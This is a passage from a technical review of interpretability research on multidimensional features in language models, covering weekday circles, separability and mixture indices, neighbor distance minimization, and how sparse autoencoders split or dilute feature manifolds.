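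Neither index rewards order or symmetry, which is one reason for caution. Suppose a cluster responds to seven equally common words and places them at irregular positions in a plane. On most axes, all seven words have different values, and even the best axis makes only one pair coincide. The exact separability index is therefore log₂ 7 − 2/7 = 2.52 bits, compared with 1.95 bits for the regular heptagon. Even if three of the points fit into one band, the product is (1 − 3/7) × 2.52 = 1.44, still above the heptagon's 1.39. The 40 by 40 grid reduces this advantage because nearby values fall into the same cell, but an irregular scatter of unrelated words could still plausibly rank above the weekdays.

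The indices also don't depend on what the points mean. If Tuesday and Friday swapped places on the weekday circle, both scores would stay the same, even though the circle would lose the calendar order that makes it striking.

Some of the unexplained clusters may therefore be sets of words with no deeper connection, while others may be real features whose meaning nobody has recognised. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring features. Settling this would take evidence other than the ranking, such as an intervention showing that a later layer uses the plane.

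### Choices inside the pipeline

Averaging over planes departs from the definition, which is based on the easiest split of the whole feature. Suppose a cluster contains one perfect heptagon, which scores 1.95 bits, and its other three planes score zero. The average is 0.49 bits, just inside the range that the researchers read as "likely separable" for toy features. Averaging can also err in the opposite direction. If a cluster contains two independent heptagons of different sizes, the larger lies in components 1 and 2 and the smaller in components 3 and 4. The three planes score 1.95, 0 and 1.95 bits, which average to 1.30. This cluster would look like a strong candidate for a single feature, but under the definition it splits into the two heptagons.

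The search also tests only two-dimensional projections, which can miss structure in higher dimensions. For example, any two coordinates of a point on a hollow sphere determine the third up to its sign, so the sphere is about as inseparable as a shape can be. But projected onto a plane, it becomes a filled disc whose two coordinates share only 0.79 bits of mutual information, however the axes are rotated. If models use many features with three or more dimensions, this method will tend to rank them too low. Engels and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason they found so few interpretable features.

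The weekday cluster itself needs more than two dimensions. Its circle usually appears in components 2 and 3, because component 1 records the feature's intensity (how strongly it is present). The circle's radius grows with intensity, so Engels and colleagues think the whole structure is best described as a cone. Components 2 and 3 show the cone along its axis. Plotting only the two largest components, as is common, would have shown it from the side.

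Gupta and colleagues also found the weekday circle in components 2 and 3 of the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In their data, though, component 1 mostly represented the time of day, because their prompts varied in clock time as well as day. So which components contain the circle depends on what else varies in the inputs.

### Did researchers find circles because they were looking for them?

Jake Mendel raised this question in Apollo Research's 2024 post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He suspected a "streetlight effect", in which people search where it is easiest to look. The weekday structure fits into two dimensions, so it is easy to see on a plot. Researchers also knew beforehand that small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, arrange those numbers in circles.

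Mendel argued that the circles were probably "the rule not the exception", and that models contain a lot of structure that researchers have missed because it is harder to plot. He thought the important finding was the order of the days, because the superposition hypothesis does not explain why Tuesday should lie between Monday and Wednesday. Adam Scherlis, in a later review of the post, agreed that the similarities between feature directions carry meaning that the hypothesis does not predict.

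One commenter questioned the part of the worry about modular addition. A circle is the natural way to represent a quantity that wraps around, so it should turn up often whether or not anyone expects it. This explains well why days and months would form circles, but it doesn't answer the broader question of how much other structure the plots fail to show.

Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the circle study, replied that most clusters did not look interesting. Of the 500 GPT-2 clusters he had plotted, he listed twelve that might have interesting structure. Besides the three circles, they included numbers arranged by value, amounts of money, and contrasts such as "long" and "short" or "up" and "down". Several of these look like ordinary one-dimensional scales. In Mistral, days and months were the only clear cases among about 2,000 clusters. Michaud concluded that interesting geometry did not seem to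 be ubiquitous, at least for these models, SAEs and this method.

His numbers are good evidence against one version of the worry, that people can see circles in almost any cloud of points. If they could, a search through thousands of plots would have produced many more circles. But the numbers don't show how common other structures are, because the researchers were still judging two-dimensional plots by eye. Michaud accepted this, and said that the models or SAEs might have been too small, or that the geometry might not be obvious in such plots. The indices don't show how common other structures are either, because they score the same two-dimensional plots, though without relying on human judgment.

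### Later searches

In 2026, Gupta and colleagues confirmed the weekday circle with a different test. They averaged the activations for each day in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, then looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. They measured distances in the full activation space, so the result did not depend on choosing a good plane. In every case, the shortest route visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed routes, ignoring starting point and direction, so chance would rarely produce this result. This test measures the order of the days, which neither index does.

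Bhalla and colleagues examined how much the original search had missed. They grouped the elements of an SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude one another. They recovered structures for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already identified from labelled examples. They also found one they had not known about, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

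These findings lend some support to Mendel's suspicion, since grouping elements differently revealed structures that Engels and colleagues had not reported. But the model, layer and SAE also differed, so the grouping may not be the only reason. Bhalla and colleagues describe the colours as lying on a curved bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. A search restricted to planes could easily underrate such a shape.

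Neither of these studies bases its conclusions on the separability and mixture indices, and nobody seems to have published calibrated cut-offs for them. Researchers could calibrate the indices by scoring each real cluster alongside artificial ones with the same number of points but with the words at random positions. This would show how often a cluster without any meaningful arrangement reaches the weekdays' score. At present the ranks of 9, 28 and 15 only compare the circles with the other 997 clusters, and nobody knows how many of those also contain multidimensional features.

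## Are values that exclude one another one feature or many?

The mixture condition of Engels and colleagues tends to split mutually exclusive values, such as the breeds of pedigree dogs or the days of the week, into separate features. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, treat this exclusivity as a reason to join them. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot also be Bob, so they regard "Alice" and "Bob" as two values of one variable.

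Huang and Hahn call a set of values that exclude one another a feature group. Its members are independent of the members of other groups. They suggest that each group is one irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' sense. A group is indeed not separable, because its members depend on one another. But Huang and Hahn overlook the other condition, that an irreducible feature must not be a mixture. A one-hot code for dog breeds qualifies as a feature group, and Engels and colleagues use it as an example of a mixture.

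### Why exclusive values might share a subspace

Huang and Hahn start from superposition. A network can let the directions of two features overlap with little interference if the features never occur together, but features that often occur together need perpendicular directions. Training should therefore give each group of mutually exclusive features its own subspace, pack the group's members closely within it, and keep different groups perpendicular.

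They checked this on the small compressing network that Elhage and colleagues used, with 40 features in two groups of 20, stored in 12 dimensions. Each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. The active feature was chosen at random and had a strength between 0 and 1. The trained network lost only 5.9% of the variation in its input. Features from different groups had perpendicular directions, features within a group overlapped, and each group took up five dimensions.

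The result depended on how many dimensions the network had. With four groups in 10 dimensions, two of the groups had to share space. With 16 dimensions, perpendicular directions began to appear inside the groups as well.

Some evidence suggests that transformers also separate independent variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes, whose outputs were combined into single tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell to about 10. When the processes depended on one another, the networks still separated them at first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and only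 gradually added dimensions for the dependencies.

### Neighbor distance minimization

In the toy network, the researchers knew the features in advance. To find the subspaces from activation vectors alone, Huang and Hahn developed neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which works as follows:

1. Multiply every activation vector by a matrix **R** that can only rotate or reflect the space. Divide the new coordinates into small blocks of equal size, such as coordinates 1–32, 33–64 and so on.
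2. For each vector and each block, find the other vector that is closest when only the coordinates in that block count.
3. Adjust **R** by gradient descent to make these nearest-neighbour distances smaller on average.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that score above a threshold, then continue training. Stop when no pair is above it.

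Short distances are a useful signal because points on a line have much closer neighbours than points spread over an area. Suppose a room's floor holds three mutually exclusive features and the vertical direction holds another group. Each activation vector is the sum of one feature from each group. The vectors fall on three lines when projected onto the floor, but they mix the two groups and spread over an area when projected onto a wall. On average, 1,000 random points on a line of length 1 are about 0.0005 from their nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.016 in a square of side 1.

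The method also has a justification that doesn't rely on feature groups. The dependence among several blocks can be measured by their total correlation,

C = H(block 1) + H(block 2) + … − H(all blocks together),

which is zero when the blocks are independent. A rotation doesn't change the last term, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers C by the same amount. A standard estimator computes a block's entropy from the logarithms of its nearest-neighbour distances, so shorter distances generally mean lower entropy and less dependence.

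This is only approximate, because NDM minimizes distances rather than their logarithms. Halving a distance of 10 lowers the objective by 5, and halving a distance of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05, although both changes lower the entropy equally for blocks of the same size. Widely spread blocks therefore have more influence than they should. Huang and Hahn found that adding the logarithm did not help in practice.

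Minimizing C also can't determine the number of blocks, because a single block containing everything has no other block to depend on. The merging threshold sets the number instead. In GPT-2 Small, with otherwise identical settings, a threshold of 0.02 produced nine blocks in each of four layers, while 0.05 produced between 12 and 15.

On the toy network with 40 features, NDM began with six blocks of two coordinates and ended with two blocks of six, each containing one group almost perfectly. On a network with four groups, pairs of blocks from the same group scored about 0.5 before merging and all other pairs scored below 0.03, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. NDM was slightly less accurate on networks with 160 and 400 features, because **R** sometimes got stuck. These experiments show that NDM can recover groups whose features overlap with one another, but not that language models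 contain such groups.

### Five tests on GPT-2

For evidence from a real model, Huang and Hahn studied two circuits in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had already worked out. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In each test, they changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the order of the names, copied one block of the resulting activation into the model's run on the original prompt, and measured how much the output changed.

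If a block holds a whole variable, most of the effect should come from that block, whatever value the variable takes. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 when a single block has all the effect. They considered scores above 0.6 satisfactory. A large or high-variance block could produce a high score just by containing a bit of everything, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension or variance.

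Their best baseline adapted the clustering method of Engels and colleagues, building subspaces from clusters of SAE elements. The table gives the raw score first, then the score per dimension, then the score per unit of variance.

| Information changed | Layer | NDM | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position of the subject | 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
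| Position of the subject | 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| Name of the subject | 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the SAE clusters, 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on principal components, and 0.21 for random axes. The SAE clusters did better in three of the 15 comparisons, all in layer 8: the raw and per-variance scores for the subject's position, and the raw score for the subject's name. NDM's raw score for the name was 0.50, which means that several blocks shared the effect.

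Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best settings for both methods, which inflates both averages. But 22 of the 24 NDM settings they tried beat the best SAE setting, so NDM's advantage does not depend on a single setting.

The starting year is an example of a concentrated variable. Replacing one block of 64 dimensions lowered the total probability of valid answers by about 30 percentage points, while replacing any other block lowered it by at most 5.4 points. In ordinary text, the same block held other words that the model was about to copy from earlier in the passage. So the variable seems to be "the token to copy", with the year as one of its values. This supports Huang and Hahn's view that different values of a variable share a subspace.

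Other blocks fit the idea less well. In layer 4, separate blocks held the previous token, the position in the text and the topic, but five of the 11 blocks held slightly different information about the most recent few tokens, and two had no clear interpretation. Each block also had at least 32 dimensions, so a variable like the day of the week, which needs between two and six, would have shared a block with a lot of other information. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values to occupy much smaller subspaces than their search could isolate.

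### Results in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked for the field of his prize. A model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Qwen copied from the prompt about 60% of the time.

To disrupt recall, the researchers took activations from a prompt with an invented name in place of Planck's. Replacing a single block of 256 dimensions with its values from these activations made Qwen give the answer in the prompt every time. To disrupt copying, they used activations from a prompt in which only the first mention of the name was invented. Replacing the same block then made no difference, while replacing a block of 64 dimensions affected only copying. Gemma also had blocks that affected mainly one of the two processes.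 With the baseline divisions, blocks that affected one process tended to affect the other too.

The researchers selected the best settings here too, and nobody had mapped these circuits beforehand. A block that disrupts recall might hold Planck's identity rather than the remembered fact. The experiment also provides better evidence about separating different variables than about grouping exclusive values. Each intervention replaced a whole block, so it could not show whether the values inside it form one feature or many.

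### Seven days stored in two ways

The weekdays show how much the two criteria can differ. Suppose all seven days are equally common and a network stores them one-hot, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The mixture index is then 6/7, or 0.857. It is at least that high because six of the seven days have a first coordinate of exactly zero, and it can't be higher because the days can't all be much closer to a flat region than their typical distance from it. If the days are on a heptagon instead, the index is 2/7, or 0.286, as calculated earlier.

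The index rises with the number of dimensions the network uses. In a space of *d* dimensions, some flat region with one dimension fewer passes through *d* of the points but not all of them. For seven equally common points, the mixture index is therefore at least *d*/7: 2/7 in a plane, 3/7 in three dimensions, and 6/7 in six. (The one-hot code uses seven coordinates, but they always add up to 1, so the points span only six dimensions.)

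The separability index also supports splitting the one-hot code. Monday's coordinate shares only 0.59 bits of information with the other six, so the index is at most 0.59, compared with 1.95 for the heptagon. For 100 equally common dog breeds, the upper bound is 0.08 bits. One rare value can always be split off with little loss of information, so a large one-hot variable would look almost separable even though its values exclude one another completely.

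Huang and Hahn's principle implies that all seven days belong together in both arrangements, but their procedure might not find this in the one-hot case because it compares blocks two at a time. The seven coordinates have a total correlation of 1.33 bits, but any two of them share only 0.035 bits, since knowing that it isn't Monday makes Tuesday only slightly more likely. Dividing the 0.035 bits by two dimensions gives 0.017, less than half the threshold of 0.04 they used on the toy networks.

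For larger groups, the gap is even wider. If the toy network had stored its 20 exclusive features at right angles, two blocks with two features each would have shared about 0.002 bits per dimension, and NDM would probably have left them separate. Huang and Hahn didn't run NDM on the 16-dimensional toy network, where perpendicular directions had begun to appear within groups. So their method, too, seems to detect a single variable only when it is tightly packed.

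### A fault of the test or a fact about the network?

The argument against the mixture test is that storing the same information differently shouldn't turn one variable into seven. Suppose one layer places the seven days of the week on a heptagon and the next encodes them as one-hot vectors. The mixture index triples, although the information about the day is the same. Someone drawing a circuit diagram would want a single variable, "day of the week", in both layers.

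Causal models also use the word "variable" this way, for a quantity that takes one of several mutually exclusive values. Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that researchers who choose different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what in the same system. A test that gives a different count whenever the way values are stored changes is a poor guide to the variables a network computes with.

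The argument for the test is that a network can do different things with the days in each layer. In the one-hot layer, setting Monday's coordinate to zero leaves the other six days unchanged. The network could also represent Monday and Wednesday together by adding their vectors, and a later layer could read out both. On the heptagon, that sum would be read as Tuesday, and removing the first coordinate makes Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all point the same way. Only the calendar keeps days from occurring together in the one-hot layer, so it is reasonable to describe that layer as holding seven features.

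Packing varies between networks for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the values. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a small network compressed 12 features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions it arranged them in a circle, with six to ten it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each a perpendicular direction. When the researchers compressed real text, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. Months can occur together in a passage, so they were not an exclusive set here, but the experiment shows how strongly the available space can affect the layout. A mixture test would tend to find one feature in the narrow network and 12 in the wide one.

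Other circles exist because a computation requires them. When the same researchers trained a network on modular addition, it used the sines and cosines of angles to do the sums. Its accuracy was 94% when they kept only those coordinates and replaced the rest with their averages, but 3% when they removed those coordinates. The mixture index can be the same for a circle that results from a shortage of space and a circle that the network uses for arithmetic.

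An SAE that gives each day its own dictionary element doesn't settle whether the days are one feature or many. Dorrell (2026) analysed an idealised version of SAE training in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* and showed that a dictionary with one element per category is stable whatever the angles between the categories, if each category is absent at least half the time. Each weekday is absent at least six-sevenths of the time, so seven elements would be a stable solution whether the days form a heptagon or a one-hot code.

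The one-hot calculation also assumes that the network is certain which day it is. Three of the hidden processes that Shai and colleagues used have three mutually exclusive states, and their transformers represented how likely each state was. The activations therefore lie at many points within a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Such a set of points usually has a lower mixture index than the three corners alone, which score 2/3. The test's result can therefore change with how certain the network is, even if the variable and the directions for its values stay the same.

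On balance, the mixture index does measure how separately a network stores a variable's values, but it is a poor way to count variables. It seems more accurate to describe one-hot weekdays as one variable with seven separately stored values. How finely to divide those values depends on what the explanation has to cover. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives the example of a door that opens only if someone pushes it hard. To explain why it opened, a model needs only two values, a hard push or no hard push. If a second effect matters too, it may need three: no push, a normal push and a hard push. Similarly, a later layer that only checks whether a shop that closes on Sundays is open needs to tell Sunday from the other days, while a layer that works out the date of a meeting three days from now needs all seven.

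## Could many one-dimensional features describe the same subspace equally well?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a circle accurately with two dictionary elements or with dozens. The number it uses depends partly on its training objective, so that number isn't a direct count of the network's features.

### One circle, two to 24 elements

To rebuild an activation vector, an SAE multiplies each dictionary element by a strength and adds the results to a fixed offset. The strengths can't be negative, because the encoder passes them through ReLU. The elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but non-negative amounts of them reach only a quarter of it. With an offset of (−1, −1), they can cover a whole circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The point (x, y) then has the strengths x + 1 and y + 1, so both elements are active almost everywhere on the circle.

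Without an offset, an SAE needs at least three elements to represent a circle. If they are evenly spaced, the SAE can reconstruct each point exactly from the two elements on either side of it. The common L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the elements' strengths, which averages tan(π/n)/(π/n) for *n* evenly spaced elements.

| Elements | Average sum of strengths, with exact reconstruction | Largest error if only one element may be active |
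|---|---|---|
| 2, with an offset | 2.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Describing the circle with more elements lowers the penalty, but by less and less. Going from four to eight elements cuts it by 17%, and going from eight to 24 cuts it by less than 5% more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found a similar pattern in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 elements on a circle. Covering the circle with many elements, each active on a small arc, lowered the total loss slightly. They point out that a large SAE might therefore use its elements for ever smaller arcs of a circle that occurs often, and never learn some of the rarer features.

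The ten dictionary elements that Engels and colleagues saw spread around an artificial circle had no preferred positions. If the points fill the circle evenly, rotating all ten elements by the same angle gives a dictionary with exactly the same loss. Two training runs could then divide the circle into different arcs, and neither set of elements would be more correct.

### When a small budget forces a split

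Dalili and Mahdavi work out how many elements a feature can require in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature occupies *d* dimensions and its vectors have length *t*. They define its covering number as the smallest number of directions that brings every point of the feature within a distance ε of the span of some *k* of them. Here *k* is the number of elements that the SAE may use on the feature at once. If *k* is at least *d*, then *d* perpendicular directions are enough and the error is zero. If *k* is smaller, the covering number is at least

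C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where C does not depend on the error.

The proof compares areas. Any *k* directions span a subspace, and the points on the sphere of radius *t* that lie within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The band's share of the sphere is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). With N directions there are at most about Nᵏ ways to choose *k* of them, so the bands can cover the feature only if Nᵏ (ε/t)^(d − k) is at least some constant. Solving for N gives the bound.

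For a circle with one active element, the exponent is 1, so cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many elements. With non-negative strengths and a radius of 1, an error of 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced elements and an error of 0.01 takes 315. For a feature that fills a six-dimensional sphere, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000 if one element may be active, by 100 if two may be, and by 10 if three may be. If six may be active, the bound does not grow as the error shrinks.

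These rates hold only for features that fill a patch of the sphere. A feature that traces a single curve needs at most about ten times as many elements to reduce the error tenfold, however many dimensions the curve spans.

The bound also doesn't apply to a circle if the SAE may use two elements on it. SAEs for language models often allow 64 or more active elements, though these are divided among all the features present in the input. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of this division on artificial data with 256 features of one to 16 dimensions, four present at a time. They used a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest elements and sets the rest to zero. Each 16-dimensional feature took about 32 dictionary elements when 64 elements were active, or 16 per feature on average, and about 647 when 32 were active.

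The four-dimensional features took about eight elements in both cases, or two per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one element for positive values and another for negative ones. So the shortage affected the largest features first, as the theory predicts. With the split description, the SAE also explained only 47% of the variation within the 16-dimensional subspaces, down from 93%.

### Why the L1 penalty favours extra directions

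Dalili and Mahdavi have a separate argument that applies even when the SAE can use as many elements as it likes. It concerns the loss

½ (reconstruction error)² + λ (sum of the strengths),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In their analysis, strengths may be negative and count at their absolute value.

The point (0.707, 0.707) lies at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1. If λ is 0.1 and the SAE has only the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best strengths are 0.607 each, because the penalty reduces each one by 0.1. The loss is 0.010 for the error plus 0.121 for the strengths, or 0.131 in total. If the SAE also has a third element pointing straight at the point, it can use that element alone, with a strength of 0.9, for a loss of 0.005 + 0.090 = 0.095. The third element lowers the loss for this point even though it lies in the plane that the first two already span and so adds nothing to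 what the SAE can represent.

The proof generalises this example. The two-element solution leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1), whose inner product with the diagonal direction is 0.141. An extra element lowers the loss at any point where the error's inner product with that element's direction exceeds λ. Every unit direction in the subspace other than the original axes has a region of such points. Adding an element along any of these directions therefore lowers the average loss over a feature whose values fill the circle or sphere evenly, provided λ is small enough compared with *t*. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that spare elements do not remain copies of the original axes, because rotating a copy by even a tiny angle reduces the loss.

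This proves that L1 training rewards splitting features. It doesn't show how much trained SAEs split them, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs, whose training doesn't penalize large activation strengths. Describing a circle with one element at a time may still help a TopK SAE, because it frees a place for another feature.

The redundancy seems modest in published SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar elements and divided the size of each group by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of its variation. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. Even perpendicular elements would have a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5, because the components only have to capture 80% of the variation. GPT-2's elements therefore overlap somewhat, and Mistral 7B's only a little.

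### Replacing elements with groups

To remove the incentive to split, Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder whose units are groups of directions. The encoder computes a vector for each group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. A group counts the same toward sparsity however its vector is divided among its axes. A penalty discourages the use of unneeded dimensions. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution under this loss uses one group, as long as the group has enough dimensions and the penalty is weak enough.

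They compared this design with three kinds of ordinary SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers per input. The grouped version divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per input. The table gives the best result among the ordinary SAEs.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
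| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption means that the main elements for a concept don't activate on some inputs, and other elements represent it instead. The grouped version had much less absorption, and a single group usually contained enough information to tell the members of a family apart. But it lost 1.3% of the model's performance, compared with 0.3–0.4% for the ordinary SAEs. A likely reason is that even a one-dimensional feature takes up a whole group of six.

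However, the test of family members favours groups, because a unit had to be active on at least half of the family's examples to qualify. An element that responds only to Monday could never qualify, although seven such elements, one for each day, would identify the day perfectly. When the researchers allowed 24 directions per family instead of six, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

The number of groups isn't a reliable count of features either. In Mistral 7B, month names activated eight groups of the grouped SAE, compared with 77 elements of an ordinary one, and the main group contained all 12 months in a ring. In GPT-2, by contrast, a single six-dimensional group responded to seasons as well as to days, months and years, for which Engels and colleagues had found three separate clusters.

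The penalty on unneeded dimensions didn't reliably recover a feature's number of dimensions. On artificial data, it reduced groups representing one-dimensional features only from about seven effective dimensions to four.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold (a curve or curved surface of values). In one, called capture, a small fixed set of elements reconstructs every point to within a chosen error. The set has at most as many elements as the manifold's embedding dimension, so at most two for a circle. The same elements are active at every point, and only their strengths change.

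Under tiling, each element is active on a limited part of the manifold. In the cleanest form, called shattering, roughly one element is active at a time, and the next replaces it as you move along the manifold. In dilution, several elements are active at each point, and these sets overlap and change gradually. Representing the manifold then takes many more elements than it has dimensions, but the elements don't divide it into separate pieces.

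Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder will capture a manifold if some *k* elements span its *k*-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of dictionary elements has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle the limit is 1/3. Eight elements evenly spaced around the circle break this condition, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. The result is therefore compatible with the argument about the L1 penalty. It describes what a suitable dictionary can do, while Dalili and Mahdavi ask which dictionary training tends to produce.

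To see which of these cases arises in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 elements, allowing between three and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they picked the few elements that best spanned it and measured how much of the manifold those elements reconstructed.

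The score peaked when about four elements were active and fell when there were fewer or more. At low budgets, unrelated manifolds shared elements. At high budgets, several redundant elements were active at each point (dilution). Even at the peak, the SAE can't be fully capturing the manifolds. The eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four of them at once would typically take ten or more active elements, and the SAE has only about one for each manifold.

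Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, using layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and kept those that explained at least about 85% of the variation. They tested these SAEs on prompts about days, years, temperatures, colours and other graded concepts. Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as they added elements, and levelled off only when the number of elements was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. The SAEs had preserved the shapes but spread each one over many partly redundant elements, so the researchers classify them as diluted.

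SAE elements didn't always correspond to neighbouring stretches of a curve. When the inputs were years, most SAEs learned some elements that respond to the final digit, and so are active for one year in every ten, and others that carry information about the decade. These elements identify a year by two variables, its final digit and its decade, whereas the manifold view identifies it by one, its position on a helix.

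Bhalla and colleagues also found only weak agreement between SAEs when they compared individual elements, but strong agreement when they compared the patterns of strengths across the points of one manifold. This suggests that the geometry the elements describe together is more stable than the elements themselves. However, some of the agreement follows from accurate reconstruction, because two SAEs that both reconstruct the same activations well must both preserve the geometry of those activations.

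### Moving along a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. For each concept, they averaged the activations within ranges of values, such as bands of temperature, then moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. The model's predictions changed gradually as the activation moved. Along the temperature manifold, for example, the researchers tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning".

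This is good evidence that position on the manifold affects the output. But the researchers moved along principal components of the activations and never adjusted the strength of an SAE element, so they didn't compare the manifold with a list of SAE elements. The gradual response is also weak evidence that the points in between have meanings of their own, because output probabilities vary continuously with activations and would change gradually along almost any short path.

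The experiment does suggest why adjusting one element at a time often works badly. Suppose an SAE has one element for each weekday, and a researcher tries to move Monday towards Tuesday by adding Tuesday's element at full strength. The sum, (1, 0) + (0.62, 0.78) = (1.62, 0.78), has an angle halfway between the two days, as intended, but its length is 1.8 instead of 1. To stay on the circle, the researcher has to weaken Monday's element at the same time. Moving along the circle therefore requires coordinated changes to the strengths of two elements, which the manifold description treats as one change of position.

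### Putting the elements back together

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many elements, their directions may not reveal which ones belong together. Under capture, the elements can be perpendicular and have a cosine similarity of zero. Under tiling, elements for distant parts of the manifold may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group elements by when they are active. They record each element as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

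p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often element *i* is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between elements *i* and *j* after the model accounts for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture produces mostly positive links, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. The method groups elements by the size of the link, regardless of sign, so it can recognise a manifold in any of these cases.

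The researchers tested whether different measures could correctly sort nine elements, the three best for each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one element is active given that another is, separated the manifolds most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between the elements' strengths failed. The test was small, but the Ising method then recovered known manifolds from a full dictionary, as well as the previously unknown one for measurement error.

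Eric Michaud had reported that in the original search for circles, his team also tried grouping elements by how often they were active together, but cosine similarity gave more interesting clusters. The Ising model may have given a different result because it treats exclusion differently. Michaud's team used an overlap score that is zero for any two elements that are never active together, whether they are neighbouring tiles that exclude each other or unrelated elements that are rarely active. The Ising model can detect exclusion between neighbouring tiles as a negative link.

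Bhalla and colleagues call this regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Elements that respond to several concepts make it harder to tell which elements belong together. Diluted manifolds, the kind they mostly found in Llama, also don't form clean groups.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of description. They found ten dictionary elements for the character count, whose ranges overlap. One covers about 35 to 55 characters, for instance, and another about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and for most counts, two elements are active. Using only these ten elements, they closely reconstructed the curve of 150 average activations, with slight kinks near the elements.

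The elements were better for discovery. The team had started with probes and made little progress, because they didn't yet know that the model tracks the line's width separately from the current count, or that it represents the width only at the line breaks. With the elements, they found both quantities without having to name them first. They used only elements to study the parts of the computation that deal with meaning, such as planning the next word.

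The curve gave a simpler explanation of how the model detects that a line is nearly full. An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares the current position with earlier ones, rotates the curve for the character count relative to the curve for the line's width. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so their inner product is largest just before the line runs out. Describing the same step with one-dimensional features requires a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. With ten features for each quantity, the table for each such head would have 100 numbers.

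The curve also explains why the model uses more than one dimension for a single quantity. If the count and the width each lay on a single line, an inner product would only multiply them, so the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two nearly match. After understanding the rotation, the researchers correctly predicted that the model must have several such heads, because one head alone could not bend the curve for the remaining space enough.

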